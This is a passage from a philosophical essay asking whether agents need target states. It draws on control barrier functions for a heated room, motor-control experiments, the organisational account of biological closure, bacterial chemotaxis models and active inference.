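where γ is a positive number. We call h a control barrier function if there is always some available action that satisfies this condition. The system may use up its margin quickly when the margin is large but only slowly when it is small. If the margin starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after a time t, so it never falls below zero.

The controller can apply this rule as a filter. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which another controller outputs an action for the task and the filter changes that action as little as the rule allows.

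Suppose a room must stay between 18 and 25 degrees. As in the earlier examples, it leaks at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so that

dx/dt = −0.1(x − T) + u,

where T is the temperature outside and u is the heating, or the cooling if u is negative. The margins are x − 18 and 25 − x. If γ is 1 per hour, the room may cool no faster than x − 18 degrees per hour and warm no faster than 25 − x. The proposed action is always to leave the equipment off.

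Suppose it is 5 degrees outside. At 21 degrees, the unheated room would cool by 1.6 degrees per hour. The rule allows up to 3, so the heater stays off. At 19 degrees, it would cool by 1.4 degrees per hour, but the rule allows only 1, so the heater must supply the other 0.4. The heater turns on at about 19.4 degrees, where 0.1(x − 5) = x − 18. From there, the least heating the rule allows gives dx/dt = −(x − 18). The room cools to 18 and stays there, with the heater supplying 1.3 degrees per hour.

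In this weather the lower limit acts like a set point. Below 19.4 degrees, the heater's output is 0.9(19.4 − x), the same as that of the earlier proportional heater with its dial set to 19.4. Someone who saw only these winter records could reasonably conclude that the room had an ordinary thermostat.

If it is 22 degrees outside, the room drifts to 22 and the controller does nothing. A two-way thermostat set to 20 with an integral term would keep removing 0.2 degrees per hour for as long as it stayed 22 outside.

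| Temperature outside | Room with limits of 18 and 25 | Room with a two-way thermostat set to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | rests at 18, heating by 2.3 degrees per hour | rests at 20, heating by 2.5 |
| 5 | rests at 18, heating by 1.3 | rests at 20, heating by 1.5 |
| 22 | rests at 22, equipment off | rests at 20, cooling by 0.2 |
| 30 | rests at 25, cooling by 0.5 | rests at 20, cooling by 1.0 |

The value of γ determines how early the controller acts. On the cold day, heating would start at about 18.1 degrees with γ at 10 per hour, while with γ at 0.2 the heater would run at every temperature in the permitted range. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar adjustment as a shift from a permissive check to an early-intervention supervisor. But even with γ at 0.2, the room's controller does nothing when it is 22 degrees outside, so acting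 early does not by itself give it a target.

A filter can also make a machine stop where nobody wanted it to. Suppose a robot is driving to a charger behind a pillar, and a filter keeps it from hitting the pillar. If the robot approaches head-on, it may stop in front of the pillar because it cannot get closer to the charger without breaking the filter's rule. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these extra resting states and calls them undesired equilibria. The robot's target is still the charger. Similarly, 18 degrees is not the room's target just because the room settles there on a cold day.

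### Errors that people leave alone

People also seem to correct some errors and ignore others, depending on the task. In 1999 John Scholz and Gregor Schöner studied people standing up from a chair. Many combinations of joint angles put the body's centre of mass in the same place. They compared repeated attempts and separated the variation in joint angles that moved the centre of mass from the variation that left it in place. More of the variation left it in place, which suggests that people were stabilising the centre of mass rather than a particular posture. The same analysis of the head found that people controlled its horizontal position less tightly than the centre of mass, and its height apparently no more tightly than the joints themselves.

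In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan showed that a controller that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and effort corrects deviations only when they interfere with the task. They called this the minimal intervention principle. Suppose you have to press on a scale with two fingers and produce a total of 10 newtons. You intend 5 from each finger, but one produces 6 and the other 4. The total is correct, so you would gain nothing by evening them out. It would also take effort and might introduce a new error, because muscle commands are noisy and larger commands are noisier.

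Later experiments tested the idea by changing the task. In 2007 Jörn Diedrichsen had people move two cursors, one with each hand. When a force pushed one hand off course, only that hand corrected, but when both hands controlled a single cursor, the other hand helped. Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012) asked people to reach for either a small dot or a long bar and pushed their arms as they moved. People reaching for the dot came back to it, while people reaching for the bar often went to a different part of it.

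Van Beers, Brenner and Smeets (2013) found evidence against the view that everyone reaching for a bar has a favourite spot on it and just corrects errors more weakly along its length. They studied several tasks with one direction that mattered and one that didn't. If people always aimed at the same spot and missed it at random, successive misses would be unrelated. In the direction that didn't matter, however, each movement tended to resemble the one before, as it would if the aim itself were wandering. In the direction that mattered, there was almost no such resemblance, presumably because people corrected their aim after each error.

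People do correct some errors that are irrelevant to their task, though. In 2017, Morehead and colleagues showed people a cursor that always moved at a fixed angle to the target, wherever they moved their hands, and told them to ignore it and reach straight for the target. Their hands still gradually drifted to the opposite side of the target from the cursor, as if to cancel the cursor's error. Some of the processes that adjust our movements therefore seem to respond to errors whether or not they matter to the task.

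Even where the principle holds, some targets remain. The two fingers can share the work in any proportion, but their total force has a target of 10 newtons. The acceptable states form a line in the state space of the two forces, and a controller can keep to that line by comparing the sum with a stored value. The person reaching for the bar also has a target distance, and can vary only where they reach along the bar's length. These experiments show that someone can act skilfully without a target for the whole state of the body, but they do not show whether anyone can act without a target for any part of it.

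### Di Paolo's adaptivity

In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later co-wrote *Defining Agency*, gave an account of organisms in which limits were central. He started from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, in which a living system continually produces the components that produce it. Di Paolo thought this was not enough to explain how anything could be better or worse for an organism. A system either keeps producing itself or falls apart, and the theory draws no distinctions among the states in which it keeps going.

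He therefore added a capacity he called adaptivity. When an adaptive system is close enough to the boundary of its viability region, it distinguishes tendencies that take it toward the boundary from those that take it away. It then acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones before they carry it across.

Suppose two cells are in a puddle that is drying out and getting saltier. One has a tough wall and survives unchanged until the salt reaches a level that kills it. The other responds to losing water, while still some way from dying, by building up a substance that holds water in. Both stay alive for the first few hours, but the first is merely robust, while the second is adaptive.

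The mathematics of limits doesn't by itself distinguish systems that act to stay within limits from systems that merely remain there. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) uses a theorem by Nagumo to show when a system can never leave a set. Roughly, the margin h must not be shrinking at the boundary, so dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. A stone in a deep hole satisfies that condition for the region inside the hole, and so does an unheated room in mild weather, though neither does anything to stay where it is. Di Paolo's definition adds that the system itself must respond to where it is heading.

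An adaptive system must detect how close it is to its limits, either directly or through a correlated variable, as carbon dioxide levels correlate with oxygen levels. Near the boundary, it must also rank moving away above moving closer, but this limited ranking doesn't require a preferred state. If the ranking covered the whole region, the system would always head for the point furthest from the boundary, and we could call that point its target. Di Paolo's definition requires a response only near the boundary, so the system can do other things elsewhere.

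The room with two limits meets the formal part of this definition, because its controller compares how fast the room is cooling with how much margin is left. Few people would call the room an agent, and Di Paolo doesn't have to either. The limits he has in mind come from the organism's own self-production, while we chose the room's limits of 18 and 25.

### Is a region merely a large target?

One could object that "between 18 and 25 degrees" is just a wide target, since Rolf and Asada's definition allows a goal to be a set of states. We can also follow Ashby's advice and choose a variable that stays constant, such as whether the room is within its limits. If a target is any set of states that a system acts to stay in, then the room and the animal that must not run out of energy both have one.

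"Target" can be used in this way, but "every agent has a target" then means much less than it did in cybernetics. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that the margin by which a system misses its goal controls what it does. Inside a permitted region, there is no such margin. When it is 22 degrees outside, the limit-keeping controller does nothing whether the room is at 19 degrees or 24. A proportional thermostat would respond differently to the two temperatures, whatever its set point. The region therefore explains why the room doesn't go above 25, but not what temperature it settles at between the limits.

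Speakman and colleagues distinguish two boundaries from a set point with some tolerance, and that distinction applies here too. Suppose a thermostat ignores any temperature within two degrees of 20 but heats the room back to 20 once it reaches 18. It tolerates the same low temperatures as the limit-keeper, but we can tell the two apart by how far they warm the room, because the limit-keeper heats it only enough to prevent a crossing.

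The objection is more persuasive when a system is outside its region. If someone leaves a window open and the room falls to 15 degrees, the margin is −3, and the rule requires the room to warm by at least 3 degrees per hour at first. The temperature then rises towards 18, and it is natural to describe the system as trying to get back within its limits. An animal that has become too hungry or too cold may be in a similar position. But an organism that has crossed the limits of survival can no longer act, so it can act to stay in its viability region but not to reach it.

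Limits alone may still seem too little for agency, since they don't determine what a system does within them. Engineers usually add a barrier rule to a controller that already has a task, and the room, which has no other task, stays idle on every mild day. Well-fed animals, though, explore and play. Ashby considered why, since they would seem safer avoiding unnecessary disturbances. He answered that they gather information this way and can use it to block more dangerous disturbances later. That may explain why curiosity is useful, but not what guides a curious animal from moment to moment. A young fox that pounces on a leaf seems to be after the leaf. An animal may therefore pursue many short-lived targets while the limits it must respect are not themselves targets.

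Still, a system can be in control while doing nothing. Frankfurt's driver leaves the wheel alone, but he would turn it if the car drifted toward the ditch. The room's controller is also ready to act on a mild day, when the temperature record looks exactly like that of an unheated room. To tell a controlled room from an unheated one on such a day, we would have to bring the room close to one of its limits and see whether anything happened.

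## How can organisms act through constraints they make themselves?

Di Paolo traced the limits of an organism to the way it produces itself. Philosophers and biologists including Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich have tried to work out what this self-production consists of. Their theory, the organisational account, starts from how an organism's parts keep one another in existence rather than from a state the organism aims at.

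### Work that builds constraints

When petrol vapour explodes in the open air, it pushes in every direction. In an engine's cylinder, the same explosion can only push the piston, which turns the wheels. The chemist Peter Atkins described work as a constrained release of energy, and here the cylinder is the constraint. But making the cylinder also took work, which a factory did before the engine ran, and the engine does nothing to replace a cylinder that wears out.

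The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that an organism's constraints must channel energy into work, and that some of this work must build constraints, including replacements for worn ones. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, adopt this work-constraint cycle and try to define its parts exactly.

They separate processes from constraints. A process transforms or moves matter or energy, as when sugar breaks down or oxygen travels from the lungs to a muscle. Something is a constraint on a process, at a given timescale, if it meets two conditions:

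1. The process goes differently under its influence than it would otherwise.
2. The features that make this difference stay the same over that timescale.

Blood vessels meet both conditions for constraining the transport of oxygen. They change the process, since without them oxygen would only diffuse slowly through the body, and they keep their shape during the minute or so that blood takes to circulate. The sugar a muscle burns fails the second condition because the process uses it up. Montévil and Mossio count the heart's architecture as a constraint, because it directs energy and is much the same after a beat as before it. The heart can look like a counterexample because it seems to act on the blood by giving it energy, but they reply that this energy comes from chemicals in the heart's muscle cells, which each beat consumes.

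An enzyme constrains a fast reaction, but it wears out, and the cell has to replace it through a slower process. That process has its own constraints, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins. If one constraint acts on the process that makes or repairs another, the second depends on the first. The dependence is direct if the first constraint acts on the last step of that process.

A set of constraints then has closure if

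- each one depends directly on another in the set,
- each one has another in the set that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and
- the set does not divide into two separate sets that are each closed.

### A cell with three parts

A real cell has thousands of constraints, but an imaginary cell with three is enough to show how the definition works. Its membrane surrounds a drop of water and contains a transporter that lets in building blocks from outside. Inside, an enzyme turns some of the building blocks into new membrane material. Others join to form new enzymes and transporters, but only because the membrane keeps them crowded together. A new transporter folds into its working shape when it enters the membrane.

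| Part | What it does | What it directly depends on | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps building blocks together and gives transporters their shape | Enzyme | Enzyme and transporter, directly |
| Enzyme | Turns building blocks into membrane material | Membrane | Membrane, directly; transporter, indirectly |
| Transporter | Lets building blocks in | Membrane | Membrane and enzyme, indirectly |

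The transporter contributes indirectly because an imported building block must still go through another step before it becomes part of anything. Each part depends directly on another and has others that depend on it. The three parts also can't be divided into two closed sets, because one part would always be alone, with nothing in its set to depend on.

Even with closure, the cell needs material and energy from outside, and it may also need things that it does nothing to maintain. If a pebble keeps a current from washing the cell away, the pebble constrains what happens to the cell, but it is outside the closed set because no part of the cell maintains it. Montévil and Mossio use membership in the closed set to draw the boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

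Closure also requires more than a cycle. Sea water becomes cloud, rain, river and then sea again, but each stage is used up in becoming the next. The sun and the ground shape this cycle, but the cycle doesn't produce either of them. A candle flame comes closer to closure, since its heat vaporises the wax that keeps it burning. Corti (2022) explains in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism* that the organisational account excludes the flame because it also requires a system to generate some distinct parts with different roles, and a flame has hardly any.

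The philosopher Justin Garson objected in 2017 that the account is still too liberal. Rider answers that this misunderstands closure, which is a deliberately general model that omits much of what distinguishes real systems from one another. That is a fair defence, but it means that closure alone may not be enough to identify organisms. Montévil and Mossio accept this, and hold that every organism has closure without claiming that everything with closure is an organism.

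### Where the norm comes from

Suppose a poison blocks the enzyme in the three-part cell. Little changes at first, but then the membrane wears thin, building blocks leak out, and the cell can no longer make new enzymes, even ones the poison would not have reached. The enzyme was making membrane material and so helping to maintain the conditions for its own replacement.

On the organisational account, this is why the enzyme is supposed to make membrane material. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines functions as causal relations subject to closure. The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. Its thumping noise is not a function, because the noise doesn't help to maintain the body. Mossio and Bich (2014) conclude that closure gives purpose, and through it norms, a basis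 in nature. A thermostat's norm has no such basis, because the thermostat lasts as long whether or not the room reaches the set temperature.

The enzyme's norm applies to an activity and need not specify a state. The enzyme succeeds if it helps replace the membrane about as fast as the membrane wears out. It can do that in a large or small cell, and the account does not make either size the correct one.

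Critics doubt that the norm follows. A cell will fall apart unless its enzyme works, just as a bonfire will go out unless it gets oxygen, and both are facts about causes. Fulda argues that being necessary for survival is different from being a means to a goal. He also thinks the account makes failure all or nothing, whereas an animal can fail to catch an insect and still survive. A defender can reply that contributions to survival come in degrees. An enzyme that works at half speed contributes less than it could, and so does a hunt that ends without a meal.

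The reply doesn't help with behaviour that shortens the animal's life. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, mention the antechinus, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. Males live longer if experimenters prevent them from mating. If the norm is to maintain oneself, these males act wrongly every breeding season, which can't be right. Organisational theorists have responded by extending closure across generations, so that the father's behaviour helps maintain an organisation that continues in his offspring. This probably saves the account, but the norm that applies to the male's mating is then no longer to maintain himself.

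The main alternative derives norms from natural selection, so a part works properly if it does what earlier parts of its kind were selected for. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, gives the example of a healthy goat born with two legs. The goat is defective by the standard of selection, because goats are supposed to have four. But having two legs need not be a failure if the norm comes only from how this goat maintains itself.

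### From keeping going to acting

The three-part cell maintains itself, but it doesn't fully meet Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's (2009) three conditions for agency. Its closed set of constraints distinguishes it from its surroundings, and it has a norm if the organisational account of norms is right. But it only floats, and it does very little to its surroundings apart from letting building blocks through its membrane, so it is hardly the active source of its interactions with them.

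We can give the cell a tail powered by its own energy, so that it produces its own movement. But if the tail always turns in the same way, the cell will swim into poison as readily as into food. Barandiaran and colleagues' last condition is that the system must use its norm to regulate its interactions. The cell meets this condition only if how it swims depends on how well it is maintaining itself. According to Fulda, Moreno and Mossio similarly attribute agency to the constraints within the closed set that adaptively regulate the organism's exchanges with its environment.

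Bich and colleagues (2016) argue that regulation requires a second layer of control. A cell needs a dedicated part that responds to a change by altering how the other constraints work, and that does not simply rise and fall with the flow it controls. The three-part cell has no such part. When building blocks run short, it makes everything more slowly and perhaps settles at a smaller size, much as the bath adjusts when someone turns the tap down. *E. coli* does have such parts for digesting sugar. When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, regulator proteins that do not digest sugar themselves let the cell switch on its genes for the enzymes that digest lactose.

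A regulator of this kind does store something, since it has to respond to particular conditions. But those conditions needn't be a state the cell is trying to reach. *E. coli* does not aim at the lactose level that turns the genes on, just as Ashby's homeostat did not aim at the 45 degrees that closed its relay.

Virenque and Mossio (2024) combine these ideas. In their view, an agent controls its interactions with the environment and adjusts its own organisation and behaviour to maintain its existence. They call that existence the agent's intrinsic *telos* (Greek for "end" or "goal"), which seems much like a target.

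### Steering by metabolism

In 1969 Julius Adler showed that the bacterium *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't digest and ignores some that it can. It therefore seems not to steer by how well it is maintaining itself. Its receptors respond to a chemical whether or not the chemical benefits the cell. Metabolism, the chemistry by which the cell feeds and rebuilds itself, produces the receptors, but on this view it doesn't influence how they respond from moment to moment.

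Unlike *E. coli*, *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to indigestible versions of the chemicals that attract it. If an experimenter blocks its digestion of one attractant, it stops responding to that chemical but still responds to the others. The evidence on *E. coli* is also less clear than it used to be. Adler found that glycerol, which the cell digests, didn't attract it, but Zhulin and colleagues later saw it swim toward glycerol at similar concentrations.

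Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, used a simulation to show that such steering needs little machinery. Their simulated bacteria live in a square containing gradients of two resources, one supplying material and the other energy. Inside each bacterium, a reaction uses both resources to make a catalyst that speeds up the same reaction. The catalyst also breaks down, so without resources it eventually disappears. The bacteria have no sensors. Each one either runs in a straight line or tumbles, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it.

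A starving bacterium contains little catalyst, so it tumbles rarely and travels far. If it reaches a rich patch, catalyst builds up, and the bacterium tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place. Egbert and colleagues call this selective stopping, and it is enough to bring the bacteria to the resources.

Egbert and colleagues report that the model reproduces some of the patterns that biologists had found in bacteria that depend on metabolism to steer. In the model, a chemical that the reaction can't use doesn't change the amount of catalyst, so it can't attract the cell. A well-fed cell stays put even if another food is nearby, much as *A. brasilense* stops responding to attractants when it already has something to digest. Where there is plenty of energy but no material, the cell produces no catalyst, so it moves on. A cell with a separate receptor for each resource would need some other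 way to combine the readings. The model is a proof of concept, though, and Egbert and colleagues leave open whether real bacteria use this mechanism.

The model stores no target amount of catalyst and never compares the actual amount with one. The receptors of *E. coli* have a set point for their activity, but in the model, richer water gives the cell more catalyst. We could make the cell settle for poorer water by increasing the number that links catalyst to tumbling. That number therefore acts as a standard of what is good enough, but the cell never corrects its catalyst back to a particular level.

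It is less clear whether the simulated bacterium is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions seem to count it as one, at least if we accept such a simple reaction as a metabolism, because it moves itself in a way that depends on how its metabolism is going. Bich and colleagues' condition seems to exclude it, because the metabolism drives the tail directly and no separate part does the regulating. It seems odd that adding a part between the metabolism and the tail would make the cell an agent, even if it steered no better than before. Having a separate regulating part may be characteristic of more flexible agents rather than of all agents.

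A later model, in Egbert's *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013), gives some idea of whether a cell loses anything by having no target. The cell dies if the product of its metabolism runs out, and it bursts if there is too much. Egbert added the bursting because otherwise the best policy would be to get as much food as possible. He compared four rules for changing the cell's food supply, each with the settings that a search had found best for survival.

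| Rule | Does it store a target level? |
|---|---|
| Keep food near a fixed level | Yes, a food level of 1.12 units |
| Get more food when product is below a fixed level, and less when it is above | Yes, a product level of 4.0 units |
| Get more food when product is falling, and less when it is rising | No |
| Switch between the first rule and the third | Yes, for food |

Each of the first three rules let the cell die in some conditions it could have survived. For example, a rule that fixes the food level gives a nearly starved cell only the ration that suits a healthy one, and the starved cell may have too little product left to rebuild itself on that ration. The cell that switched between rules survived in more conditions than any of the others.

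The rule that responds to falling and rising product matters most to the question of targets because it is satisfied whenever the product is steady, whether there is a lot of it or a little. We could call zero change its reference, as Yin calls zero slip the fly's reference, but that would not give the cell a level of food or product to aim at. So in this model a cell can keep itself alive across many conditions without a target level, but it does better with one. The result depends on arbitrary settings, including the level at which the cell bursts, so it is weak evidence about how often real bacteria store targets.

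### Agents defined by where they end up

The philosopher Denis Walsh defines agents by what they attain, not by how their parts maintain one another. As Fulda presents the view, a goal is an end-state that a system tends to reach with persistence and plasticity, by drawing on a repertoire of possible responses to affordances. Affordances are features of the system's situation that help or hinder its pursuit of the goal. Glucose, for example, affords nourishment only to something that can digest it, even though its molecules are the same everywhere.

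The definition does not depend on what the system is made of, and Fulda compares this with the study of fluids. Honey and water both resist flowing to some degree, and a theory of viscosity can describe how they flow without describing their molecules. Similarly, a cheetah and an amoeba can both chase prey, although one uses legs and the other engulfs what it catches.

Walsh's approach is good at explaining why an organism does one thing rather than another. A full account of the chemistry explains what made the bacterium swim to the left. But, Fulda argues, it doesn't show that the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire to get to the glucose if the usual pathway had failed. Egbert's report that *E. coli* without its normal receptor machinery still shows a limited form of chemotaxis gives this some support, but he takes the result as a sign that the cell has several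 mechanisms working at once. If so, the remaining mechanism was already working when the other was lost, and the cell didn't switch to it to reach the goal.

Fulda thinks the two accounts complement each other. The closure account explains what physically makes something an agent, but it reduces goals to causes and effects. Walsh explains behaviour by its goals but leaves the organism's internal workings unexplained. Fulda would therefore use Walsh's definition to pick out agents and closure to describe their physical makeup.

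If we define agents by closure and regulation, agency doesn't require a target state. An agent needs only to act in ways that help maintain it, and we have to find out in each case whether it also tends toward some end-state. Defining agents by the end-states they attain would instead make having a target part of the definition.

### Does the whole organism do anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne entirely reject the recent enthusiasm for agency in biology. They criticize the idea that an organism has a capacity to direct itself toward goals that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

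One argument is that no experiment could show that a whole organism, rather than some part of it, caused an effect. To find out whether one thing causes another, biologists change the first and see whether the second changes. They can change a protein, a temperature or the acidity of a cell, but they cannot change a whole organism while leaving all its parts as they were. When biologists look for what controls an activity of the whole body, they often find a part. The daily rhythms of mammals, for example, depend largely on one cluster of neurons in the brain.

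DiFrisco and Gawne don't deny that large-scale features affect small-scale ones. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, and the channels change the voltage. But biologists discovered this through ordinary experiments, and nobody calls the voltage an agent. Saying that a wound heals because the animal has the goal of healing doesn't help either, because it doesn't explain why some wounds fail to heal, and we would have inferred the goal from the healing in the first place. When organisms seem to pursue goals, DiFrisco and Gawne would explain the behavior by natural selection and the feedback mechanisms it has produced. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all life risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

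The organisational account can answer the argument about testing because it doesn't need the whole as an extra cause. Every dependence in the three-part cell is between two parts, and an experimenter could test each one by disabling one part and watching the rest. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, claim that parts related in this way have causal powers they would not have separately. But this can mean something modest, such as that a transporter moves nothing into a cell unless it sits in a membrane. Cuciniello observes that DiFrisco and Gawne largely exempt the organisational account from their criticism and allow that it may be a defensible form of holism.

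DiFrisco and Gawne's remaining objection is that, in this account, cell biology explains agency but agency explains nothing further. A survey of biological agency for the John Templeton Foundation (2023) suggests an answer by comparing agency with immunity and metabolism. Citing immunity alone doesn't explain a recovery from measles, but the word is still useful because it groups together what various cells and antibodies achieve, and biologists can then ask which animals have immunity and how it works. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accepts that bold claims about agency would need strong support, but objects that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen a broad target.

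The comparison with immunity works only if the things we call agents are alike in some important way. Steering by metabolism may be one such similarity, since it lets us predict which bacteria will waste time on chemicals they can't digest. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that this prediction comes from the mechanism, and that we could still make it without the word "agency". They would be right about that, but if the word only classifies, it doesn't need to predict anything. Whether a bacterium acts or merely undergoes what happens to it is a question of classification.

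Their argument weakens Walsh's account more. They insist that evidence for a goal must include more than the outcome the goal is supposed to explain. Walsh's defenders can point to what the organism would have done in other circumstances, which we can test by moving the glucose. But the results will usually fit several possible goals, including reaching the glucose, being nourished and leaving descendants, and Walsh's definition rules out looking inside the bacterium to decide between them.

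### Is the organisation itself the target?

Virenque and Mossio speak of an intrinsic *telos*, so one could object that the organisational account only replaces one target with another. A thermostat aims at a temperature, and perhaps an organism aims at its own organisation. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) argues similarly that systems that produce themselves have the implicit goal of self-maintenance. It adds that a goal need not be an end-state, since it can be to stay within a certain part of the state space.

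If a target is a stored reference, the objection fails for the three-part cell. No part of it contains a description of the whole cell, and nothing compares the cell with such a description. In a real cell, the DNA is another constraint, which the cell uses to make proteins, rather than a stored reference for the whole cell. Some enzymes check the DNA for damage, but no part of the cell measures how the cell's overall organisation differs from what the DNA specifies.

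The objection is stronger if a target is a return state. The cell in Egbert's later model returns to a steady level of product after a small disturbance, as long as its food supply stays the same. But the model has another stable state, in which no product is left and the cell is dead. If returning to a state were enough to make that state a goal, death would be as much the cell's goal as life is.

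The objection is most plausible if a target is a permitted region, meaning all the states in which the organism is closed, with its parts still maintaining one another. That region is very large. For example, *E. coli* makes different enzymes on lactose than on glucose, but it is equally closed on both. If we say that the cell aims to stay closed, we imply that it must not fall apart, but we have no measure of how far a healthy cell is from its goal.

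Self-maintenance is also too common to be what makes something an agent. Busseniers and colleagues describe a mixture in which chemical a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. All of the a disappears, while b and c last indefinitely by replacing each other. They suggest that we can think of a chemical as having the goal of remaining in the mixture, with the reactions that produce it as its actions. In that sense, b has a goal and acts to achieve it. Although the mixture persists, as an organism does, the organisational account excludes b and c because each is used up in becoming the other, so neither is a constraint.

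## Can there be a fixed target if the organism keeps changing?

The chemicals b and c last because each turns into the other, and few people would say that either is trying to do anything. But according to the free energy principle, we can describe anything that persists as if it were pursuing a target. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the principle in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to all living things. It is probably the most general target theory. Unlike a thermostat, however, an organism may need to be in different states at different times of its life, which is a problem for the principle. A tadpole dies out of water, but the toad it becomes drowns if it can't get out.

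### Keeping to likely states

The surprisal of a state x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of finding the system in that state. A state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Surprisal measures how improbable a state is, not whether anyone feels surprised. A woman's body temperature is close to 37 °C for nearly all of her life, so 37 °C has a low surprisal for her and 30 °C has a very high one.

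Friston argued that a system can persist only if it keeps to a limited range of states, which means that its average surprisal stays low. We can therefore describe it as if it acted to keep surprisal low, but it may not be acting at all. A marble in a bowl on a moving train, for example, is usually near the bottom and rarely high up the side, so its surprisal rises with its height. When it rolls down, it moves to a less surprising state only because gravity pulls it there.

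An organism has no direct access to the probability of what it senses. Friston's free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprisal of the sensations, which is higher when they are less probable. A system could in principle calculate free energy from its sensations and a generative model, which is a statistical model of what causes them. If the system expects 20 degrees and senses 17, it can reduce free energy by revising its estimate or by warming the room. Active inference is the theory that treats perception and action as these two ways of reducing free energy. An expectation that the system will not revise works like a goal, because only action can remove the mismatch.

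### The shape of a preference

Suppose p is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at μ. Its precision π is one divided by its variance, so a narrow curve has a high precision. The surprisal is then

−ln p(x) = ½π(x − μ)² + a constant.

A system that moves toward lower surprisal, at a speed proportional to the slope, obeys

dx/dt = κπ(μ − x),

where κ is a positive constant. This is the proportional heater again, with μ as the set point and κπ as the strength of the correction. If κ is 1, the earlier heater, with its dial at 20 and a strength of 0.9, corresponds to a bell curve centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of about 1.05. Doubling the precision would make the heater respond twice as strongly to the same error.

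Now suppose that p is flat between 18 and 25 degrees and zero everywhere else. The surprisal is ln 7, or about 1.95, at every temperature in the range, and infinite outside it. The room therefore has two limits but no preferred temperature between them. A controller that followed only the slope of the surprisal could not detect a limit before reaching it, because the slope is zero throughout the range. It would have to look ahead, and active inference allows for this by judging actions partly by the surprisal they are likely to lead to.

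A ranking with no highest option is harder to express this way. Probabilities must add up to one, so p cannot keep rising forever as an investor's wealth grows. We would have to set a level of wealth beyond which she stops wanting more, or at least stops expecting it.

So whether the principle implies a target or limits depends on the shape of p, and p can come from different sources. The heated room and the unheated summer house both settled at 18.5 degrees, so if the same random draughts disturbed their temperatures, long records from the two would form the same cluster. Reading p off those records gives both rooms a preferred temperature of 18.5 degrees, while reading it off the heated room's dial gives that room a preferred temperature of 20.

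### The governor as an agent

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, applied active inference to Watt's governor, whose swinging arms regulate an engine's supply of steam. They describe the governor as if it observed the angle of its arms, θ, and had a model of what produced that angle:

θ = x + z,

dx/dt = −α(x − θ₀) + w.

Here x is the hidden state of the engine, θ₀ is the angle at which the arms come to rest, and z and w are random terms that express uncertainty. The number α says how quickly the hidden state returns to θ₀. If α is small, reducing free energy amounts to passive perception, in which the estimate of x follows the observed angle. If α is very large, the estimate stays at θ₀, and only action can bring the observed angle into line with it. The action a then changes at the rate

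da/dt = −cπ(θ − θ₀),

where c is a positive constant and π is the precision of the observation. To match the engine, Baltieri and colleagues set π equal to k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes of speed) and k relates the angle of the arms to the turning force of the steam. With a suitable choice of c, the result is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near its resting point.

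The translation is exact, but some of its terms are strange. For example, doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the supposed precision of the observation. A heavier flywheel makes the engine slower to change speed, but it doesn't make the angle of the arms harder to measure.

The governor's target angle changes with the load on the engine. The resting angle θ₀ satisfies cos θ₀ = G/k, where G is the load. If G is half of k, θ₀ is 60 degrees, and if someone connects more looms until G is 0.71 of k, θ₀ falls to about 45 degrees. The governor's "preference" is therefore only the angle to which the machine returns under a given load.

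Baltieri and colleagues say that looking for the model inside the governor would be a category mistake, because the uncertainties belong to an observer and the large α is an assumption made for convenience. It would be like saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron before it moves. They add that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls.

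If the same mathematics can describe either machine as the agent, we can't use it to determine which of them, if either, is one. Baltieri and colleagues suggest looking at asymmetry in the interaction, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde do when they require an agent to be the active source of some of its interactions. Even this may not settle the question for the governor, because the engine supplies the power while the governor's arms control how much steam the engine gets.

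Supporters of active inference also disagree about what it says about agents. In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, Bruineberg distinguishes three readings and finds that agency means something different in each. One centres on inferring the causes of sensations, one is cybernetic, and one is enactive and centres on affordances. On the cybernetic reading, which *Inference to the Best Prediction* defends, the best predictions are those that help an organism control its essential variables under many disturbances. This connects p to survival rather than to whatever happens often, so it would exclude the marble. But we then need biology to establish which variables are essential, and to what.

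The principle also has to separate a system from its surroundings, and it does so with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between inside and outside. Once we know the values of these variables, learning about the outside adds no information about the inside. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) object that an organism has to produce whatever separates it from its environment, while the theory assumes a blanket. They also doubt that organisms have such blankets, since radiation and gravity, for example, act directly on the inside of a body, though they allow that a careful definition of "inside" might meet this challenge.

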